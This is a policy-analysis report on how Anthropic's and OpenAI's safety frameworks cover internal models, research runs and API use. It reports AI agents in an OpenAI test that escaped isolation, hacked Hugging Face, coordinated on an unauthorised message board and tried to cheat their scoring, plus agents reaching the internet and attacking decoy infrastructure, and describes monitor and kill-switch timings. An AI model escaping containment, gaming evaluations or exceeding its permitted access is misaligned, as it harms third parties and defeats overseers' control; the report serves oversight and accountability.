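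A more serious objection to narrow triggers is that the company alone judges what is significant, and it can be wrong. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This happened in research rather than in a product, but a release decision can fail in the same way. If a company uses its first guess about a model's abilities to decide how closely to examine it, guessing too low also makes the company less likely to discover the mistake.

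OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This trigger is more concrete than "frontier" and easier to apply, because OpenAI can give a new model and Sol the same tests. The wider coverage is expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

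OpenAI is preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework that is meant to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, which could make the first external release less important as a trigger.

### How outsiders could check the decision

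Anyone with API access can compare a new model with older ones on public benchmarks. GPT-4.1's coding scores were a good reason to ask why it didn't count as a frontier model, but they weren't enough to settle the question. Coding benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a model that refuses to help may still be able to. OpenAI runs its own assessments on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and that ordinary customers can't get.

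Companies could publish their automated test scores for every release and explain in a sentence why they did or didn't treat the model as covered. OpenAI already compiles such scores for covered models in reports to its Safety Advisory Group. It could redact dangerous details, as it does in other disclosures. Readers could then see whether an excluded model had come close to a threshold.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer might therefore confirm that Anthropic had decided whether a model was significantly more capable without judging whether the decision was right.

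*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement that OpenAI began in November 2026, under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could also check OpenAI's decisions about which models and updates its commitments cover, if their agreed scope allowed it. They would need a list of the models and updates that OpenAI had left out, because a sample of covered models would not include any that OpenAI had wrongly excluded.

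## Do the commitments cover models used only inside the company?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cover some internal use in their commitments, but mainly to address the risk that a model causes harm on its own, for example by sabotaging research or escaping supervision. They promise much less about employees who ask a model for help with a weapon, and Google makes a similar distinction. Each company also decides for itself when an unreleased model is risky enough for its commitments to apply.

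### When Anthropic has to report on an internal model

Anthropic's main promise about internal models is to publish an account of their risks, called a Risk Report. Its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as current. Under that version, Risk Reports cover every public model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, and that these risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report.

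In high-stakes settings, where people rely heavily on a model with access to sensitive systems, a misaligned model could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threat to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. Automated research is also a threat because AI that does the work of large research teams could speed up AI development so much that all the other threats arrive very quickly.

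At a minimum, Anthropic has to include any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but it doesn't define those words. If ten thousand copies of a model ran experiments around the clock and a researcher approved their plans each morning, Anthropic could argue that the research was not fully autonomous. Coverage would then depend on the vaguer question of whether the risks were significantly greater than before.

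Because the next Risk Report can be up to six months away, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. But Anthropic has no deadline for making that determination. Staff could use a model for three months before Anthropic made the determination, and Anthropic would still meet the commitment if it published four weeks later.

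This rule leaves out weapons, although Anthropic considers them when deciding whether a new public model needs an early analysis. Suppose Anthropic trained a model for its own biologists that was much better than its other models at designing pathogens, but no better at AI research or at deceiving people. Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis of that model until releasing it. If the model qualified on other grounds, Anthropic would also have to assess its weapons risk, because it examines every model in a Risk Report for all the main threats.

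The internal rule is broader than the public one in one respect, because it depends on risk as well as capability. An existing internal model could therefore come into scope if it were given control of more sensitive systems, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

All of these are duties to report. Anthropic does not promise in its policy to test a model before staff start using it, but in practice it does more than the policy requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review before internal deployment and describes how the company monitors internal use, with automated checks after the fact, isolated computing environments and classifiers that can block a model's actions.

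### What OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its requirements on how dangerous a model is. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The table arranges OpenAI's requirements for each type of risk by stage.

| Level the model has reached | During development | Large-scale use inside OpenAI | External deployment |
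|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misalignment | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls |
| Critical, any of the three | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls | The same | The same |

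The general rule for the High level seems to cover use by staff, because OpenAI refers elsewhere in the framework to agents "deployed only internally". But the biological entry is narrower and lets employees use a model at that level without safeguards against misuse.

A model reaches High for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. This describes use inside the company, yet OpenAI does not have to monitor what the model does unless the model has also reached a threshold for another risk. OpenAI treats High mainly as a sign that the safety and security work needed at Critical should already be well advanced.

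OpenAI is stricter about hacking because a model that is good at it might get past the isolation and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI might then lose its ability to track every other risk. The framework also mentions a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to models that can act for long periods without direction, but OpenAI left the milestones for internal use to be decided later.

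At the Critical level, OpenAI no longer relies on trusting its staff, and says its approach will have to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. It applies extra safeguards even to models that it only forecasts will become Critical. A model can reach this level for self-improvement if it produces a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. AI could change OpenAI's research for a long time before a model meets that threshold.

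OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers less internal use. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but it doesn't specify the cases, and it assesses internal use only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework could therefore cover an internal model that disabled its own monitoring, but not one that helped an employee make a nerve agent. This gap is significant because the document addresses much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For weapons, OpenAI applies that lower threshold only to models it has deployed externally.

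### Why the companies trust staff more than customers

Anthropic set out the argument most clearly in May 2025, when it changed its security standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, meaning that Anthropic did not promise to stop them from stealing the model. The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

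Anthropic explained that its weapons scenarios involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk. The scenarios for automated AI research mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within and did not depend on stolen weights.

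The risk of misuse depends partly on how many people can use a model. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to build a biological weapon if a model helped. An app with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 200 chance of employing even one. Vetting should reduce that chance further.

But the calculation assumes that dangerous people are spread at random. A foreign intelligence service can deliberately place someone in the company, or bribe or threaten an employee. Anthropic's argument is therefore good for lone attackers but weaker for states, although states also have their own weapons experts and may need less help from a model.

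The other reason for giving staff more freedom is that safety testers need a model that doesn't refuse. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a rule that systems open to general customers had to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards. Internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted users required access controls and monitoring instead. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for this level of weapons risk, but it does not restate the rule on internal use.

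This is a fair exchange for testers, who get a less restricted model but work under supervision. It is harder to justify for everyone else. An engineer who uses Claude to fix the billing system does not need answers about pathogens, so research is no reason to turn off the biological classifier for that engineer.

A mistake at Anthropic shows how the exchange can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that a setting intended only for internal use accidentally turned off the bioweapon classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors. The same setting turned off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found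 no evidence of misuse, though the missing logs may have limited what it could find.

The gap began in the same month that Anthropic described its potentially dangerous employees as relatively few. It let fifty thousand people use the model without classifiers, because software treated them as internal users. The company had presumably not vetted them as carefully as its own researchers. The monitoring that was supposed to make up for weaker safeguards also failed for the same reason. If a company bases its safeguards on having a small, trusted staff, it needs to keep checking who has the internal version.

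### The dangers that vetting doesn't reduce

Background checks don't prevent a model from causing harm without anyone asking it to. This risk is central to the argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's report on internal deployment. A company is likely to use its strongest models on its own research first. If those models improve the next ones, progress could accelerate out of public view, and a misaligned model might gain influence over its successors before anyone noticed. Apollo also warned that a few people in control of such a company could gain enormous power even if the models did as they were told. It recommended that frontier safety frameworks cover internal deployment.

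Anthropic's own analysis supports much of this. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the types of misalignment it considers most probable are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use. This makes sense because an internal copy of Claude may have access to the code that trains the next Claude, while a customer's copy may have access to the customer's files. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also began with models in internal testing.

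The two companies' internal rules therefore focus on the right danger, but they leave out most misuse by people. Anthropic acknowledges the problem by recommending that, when AI can automate research, every developer in the industry should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This includes help from "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". The developer would probably need an internal usage policy and controls that not even the chief executive could get around.

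That is a much higher standard than excluding insiders because they are relatively few. The two positions can be reconciled, since the May 2025 change concerned weaker models and the recommendation concerns far more capable ones. But it is only a recommendation, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following it unilaterally.

### Models that outsiders heard about later

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

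Outsiders can't easily tell whether the 30-day rule applied during those weeks. According to an analysis covered by the news site gentic.news, it was unclear whether Anthropic had formally determined that the internal model was in scope. If it had not, the 30 days never started. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the dates when internal use began and when it made any such determination. Neither date would help a competitor much.

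The August Risk Report was more informative about another model, revealing that Anthropic was using an unreleased "Model 2" that was stronger than Mythos 5, then its best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models "heavily" for coding and for tasks the models did on their own. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates internally without intending to release them.

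Model 2's scores give some idea of what outsiders would otherwise have missed. 吕 reports that Anthropic tested the model on 449 real problems from its own research and development. Model 2 solved 62.8%, and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. But on a broader capabilities index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

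Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several good reasons for keeping such a model private. It might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Specialisation would fit the scores, since Model 2's lead was largest on Anthropic's own research problems. A specialised model could matter a great deal for automated research and never be released, so a framework that applied only after external release would never cover it.

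### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

Anthropic's rules about internal models depend heavily on whether AI has started to automate its research. It meets its threshold for this if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

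Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

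In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to clarify that the threshold would not be met in this second way if AI were doing much of the research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of improvement were diminishing. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. But under this definition a company could hand over a large part of its research to AI without reaching the threshold, as long as its models didn't improve any faster.

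METR has examined Anthropic's claims about this several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, but METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

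In the August report, Anthropic wrote that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

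On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of Anthropic based on extensive internal data. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises these results and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said it looked to her, from reading the study and Anthropic's policy, as if the threshold had already been crossed.

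Unreleased models affected the estimate. Their results make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. So internal models can be risky, and they also provide evidence the public doesn't have about the speed of AI progress.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

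This was still much better access than METR had for a different review a few weeks earlier. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication, though it made no redactions. Outside reviewers of a company's internal models can check the company's argument or the data behind it, but only checking the data can reveal that the company has left something out.

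### What Anthropic's threshold triggers

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that a day earlier the company had said Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing a doubling or expecting one.

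Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. In an earlier amendment to the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only in hindsight. Late detection also weakens the 30-day rule on internal models, which requires nothing until Anthropic notices that the risk has increased.

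Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause development or withdraw a model. Instead, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings
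- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for finding them
- publish Risk Reports on this work, with external review

Some of this was under way before November. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the jailbreak goal for its chemical and biological classifiers on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with its bug bounties.

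The logs matter most for internal use. They would cover employees as well as models, so they would address some of the misuse that Anthropic's reporting rule leaves out. But Anthropic says its list only summarises plans from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents, including its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". The threshold also sets no deadline for finishing the logs.

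The rule on external review is firmer, but it's unclear whether it applies yet. Anthropic must get a full outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold for automated research. Since Anthropic based its November determination on future models, it could say that none of its current models is highly capable and that the rule doesn't yet apply. The list of plans suggests otherwise, because it promises external review once the threshold has been met, without mentioning a particular model. Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 14 August, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027 and should show which reading Anthropic has adopted.

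If the full review applies, it is fairly demanding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has to approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost no redactions and can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable, which would help readers who can't see the most important evidence, as with METR's study.

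A highly capable model could also require Anthropic to delay development in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay if it can't. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. It must then match their safety measures, and delay if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information about competitors needed to establish either case. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

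## What did OpenAI's 2026 incidents show about coverage of research use?

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that was "not intended for release". A framework that applied only to released models would not have covered it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some research but required little protection for a test like this one.

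### What happened in July

The test was ExploitGym, in which models develop attacks on software. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. According to OpenAI, nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR (Wijk and Cotra) and Redwood Research (Greenblatt) investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at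 more than 70,000.

The agents seem to have wanted a good score. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. At least one agent recognised that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part.

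These events took place between 7 and 13 July, which OpenAI defined as the incident period. But OpenAI had already begun a security response on 5 July, after one of its internal services failed, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. So the agents were still coordinating more than a week after the company first noticed a problem.

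### Why OpenAI was not monitoring the model

At the time, OpenAI monitored some of its research, concentrating on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning. It considered these most dangerous because they combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". Inference means running a model to get answers or actions from it, as in an evaluation. The July model, which OpenAI had underestimated, ran without monitoring.

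The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require OpenAI to do more. A model at the High cyber level needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour only before large-scale internal use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether an evaluation with more than a thousand agents counts as large-scale internal use. If the evaluation counts as development, the framework required OpenAI to secure the model but not to monitor its behaviour.

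The July model was probably at the High level. 日本時事新聞 reports that it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High. OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, only later, so the stricter rule that Critical models need safeguards during development did not apply to the July model.

OpenAI had already identified the risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, published two months earlier, which lists "evading the controls of a model developer" as a form of loss of control. But the framework says only that OpenAI's risk assessments "may" take place during development.

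OpenAI's own later tests are the strongest evidence that coverage was the problem. Based on them, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its products used at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate protection but did not apply it to this research. But OpenAI has an interest in saying that its products were safe, and readers can't repeat the tests.

Another experiment suggests that the agents' behaviour was not isolated. OpenAI added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Better training may therefore prevent much of this behaviour, but a company that tests models with reduced safeguards should expect some of them to misbehave.

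### What OpenAI changed in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model work in its research clusters if the model could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. That run resumed on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September.

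The new monitoring rules cover evaluations explicitly. They are stricter for Astra than for other models:

| Research activity | Monitoring before the incident | August rule for models at least as capable as Sol | Rule for Astra from 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Mainly frontier runs | All | All |
| Evaluations with tools | Some | All | All |
| Other work with tools | Mainly internal deployments | No new requirement | All |

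The monitoring begins with small detectors that read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is sensible because the work stops when people are unsure. But even if everyone meets the targets, a model could keep running for about an hour after the system first detects the activity.

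The monitoring overhead is roughly 20%, but it varies a lot between types of work. A company might want to leave some research unmonitored partly to free that computing power for more experiments.

Astra came under the wider rule because of its abilities, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use. OpenAI took these steps more than three weeks before it confirmed the designation.

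### Another agent gets online

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the company took 2.5 hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026).

Detection was much better than in July. But if the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the response was too slow by OpenAI's own standard, under which the teams should have paused the work after 30 minutes unless they were sure nothing was wrong. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

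In November, OpenAI introduced a system for stopping models faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system connects "every research inference workload" and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs. If the system fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

Control Room shortens only the time between deciding to stop research work and stopping it. It would have helped little in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. OpenAI now also stops research work automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so staff would not need to make that decision in a similar case.

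### The three stages in OpenAI's November statement

On 18 November, OpenAI described how it now handles a frontier model from training to release. The model goes through three stages, and it has to pass a safety review before moving to the next one. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's main measures are as follows:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI says it does |
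|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Keeps training off the internet, monitors all frontier-model inference, and stops work automatically if a model gets online |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work outside those environments | Tests its alignment first, applies cyber and biological classifiers, and monitors all frontier-model inference |
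| External deployment | Outside people and organisations use it | Runs more safety tests, publishes the results in a system card, and investigates misuse after release |

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It regularly tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI says it is strict at this stage because the models haven't finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do. In one case, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

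The second stage begins when staff can use the model outside the isolated environments, for example in an internal version of ChatGPT. It may then have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. It also checks how easy the model is to monitor, which depends partly on whether the model writes down its intention to cheat.

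OpenAI says it sets up the cyber and biological classifiers in the same way for staff as for the public. This improves on the Preparedness Framework, which lets employees use a model at the High biological level without any safeguards against misuse. An engineer who asks the internal version for help with a pathogen should now encounter the same classifier as a customer. Staff who use Codex also normally have to use an automatic reviewer that returns risky actions to them for a decision.

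Outside users bring more kinds of work, and some deliberately try to make a model cause harm. OpenAI therefore repeats its automated attacks on the safeguards before release and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also rechecks the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. After release, it looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, which a classifier checking one conversation could miss.

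### What is still outside the rules?

OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework but has not yet done so. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

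The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework. The November statement describes the company's practices but does not replace the framework. The framework never required OpenAI to apply the biological classifier it uses for the public to its staff, so the company could stop doing so without breaking the framework. Such a change might also attract less attention than a change to the framework.

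The practices also have limits. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use with tools, and that it monitors all frontier-model inference in the research and internal stages. But someone has to decide which models count as frontier, and the August rule depends on a comparison with Sol. OpenAI has not made an equivalent promise about weaker models.

This matters because OpenAI missed the July model by underestimating it. A company usually learns what a new model can do by evaluating it, so it has to decide whether to monitor the first evaluation without knowing the results. If OpenAI wrongly guesses that a model is weaker than Sol, it could repeat the mistake. It could avoid this by monitoring every new model's first evaluations and relaxing the monitoring only when the results justify it. That would take fewer resources than permanently monitoring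 every small model.

Control Room covers more research than the monitoring rules do, because it connects weak models as well as strong ones. OpenAI can therefore stop an unmonitored model quickly, but only if someone notices a problem.

Evaluations outside the company may be another gap. When OpenAI announced Astra's cyber abilities, it said it would give outside testers "recommended security controls" for their riskier work, but it did not say the testers would have to use them.

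### Did the framework fail or work?

One reading is that the framework failed because its stricter rules did not cover an important kind of research. The July test combined a capable model, weakened safeguards and more than a thousand agents. OpenAI would probably have required more protection if it had planned to release the model, but the lack of a release plan did not make the test any safer for Hugging Face.

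A defender of the framework could reply that it was never meant to prevent this break-in, which was far less serious than the catastrophes OpenAI designed it for. The framework also required security controls during development, so the failure was partly that those controls didn't work. Axios reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security.

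These points are fair, but they don't justify the framework's approach to research. If the only required protection can fail, a second one is needed, and OpenAI now agrees that isolation is not enough. The same gap could have been much more serious with a stronger model, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The other reading is that the framework worked because reaching a threshold led to a pause. This is largely true of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development as the framework required. OpenAI acted before it was certain about the model's abilities. On 18 August, a significant number of research tasks were still waiting to meet the new security standard. OpenAI would not have accepted those delays if it ignored its thresholds.

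But the framework doesn't explain all of the pauses. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. It also says it used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its systems after the incident. We don't know how strictly OpenAI would have treated Astra if the July agents had stayed inside their test.

The framework therefore deserves some credit for Astra, but it did little to prevent the July incident. Thresholds can work well once a company knows a model is dangerous. Research also needs basic protection before then, because part of its purpose is to find out whether the model is dangerous.

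### Who can check OpenAI's account?

Wijk and colleagues had better access than most outside researchers. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and they state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. But OpenAI decided which dates counted as the incident, and six days is a short time to study more than a thousand agents.

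A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms, and argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. This would help them find out why the agents behaved as they did.

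The four groups of assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November could provide more regular checks. OpenAI's rules for the arrangement cover conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They also work within an agreed scope, and assessors whose scope included only models approaching release would not have seen the July prototype.

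A court may also examine what OpenAI knew. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's explanation that it underestimated the model may be a weak defence, since California's argument is about what the company should have expected. The lawsuit could reveal internal records that OpenAI would not have published voluntarily.

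OpenAI has since started to disclose more incidents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. The system is voluntary and separate from any reports the law requires, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI to find incidents and decide which to publish.

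Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results, or did things their users had not wanted. Anthropic disclosed that an internal setting had left its contractors without classifiers or normal monitoring, although no model escaped. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had safeguards for customers that they failed to apply to work they treated as internal.

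## Do the same safeguards apply in consumer apps and through the API?

The safeguards against help with biological weapons are mostly the same in both, because Anthropic and OpenAI run their classifiers on their own servers, which handle requests from both the chat app and the API. For most other harms, the safeguards differ. Much of what protects a person using ChatGPT or Claude is built into the app, and a developer who uses the same model through the API has to build a substitute or go without. Frontier safety frameworks contain little about these app safeguards, because most of the harms these safeguards prevent are far smaller than a catastrophe.

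### What the developer takes over

In a chat app, the company writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The company might use it to tell the model to refer people to official sources for voting information, or to take care with someone who seems distressed. The company also decides how to check users' ages and what parents can control.

In the API, the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it empty, chooses the model's tools, adds any extra filters and decides who can sign up. Some companies also let developers fine-tune the model.

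Suppose someone spends three weeks asking a chat app for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses at first. The person then finds a jailbreak, but a classifier cuts off the answer. If the classifier misses the answer, slower monitoring may flag the conversation later, and the company can close the account.

Now suppose the same person uses a study app that a small firm has built on the API. The firm's system prompt might describe all its users as biology students, which could make the model more likely to answer. The classifier still runs, but everyone shares the firm's account, as the tutoring firm's pupils did. OpenAI described a partial remedy in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. Developers can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can see which requests come from the same person and block only that person. OpenAI said it might cut off developers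 who had repeated problems with biological requests and declined to use the identifier.

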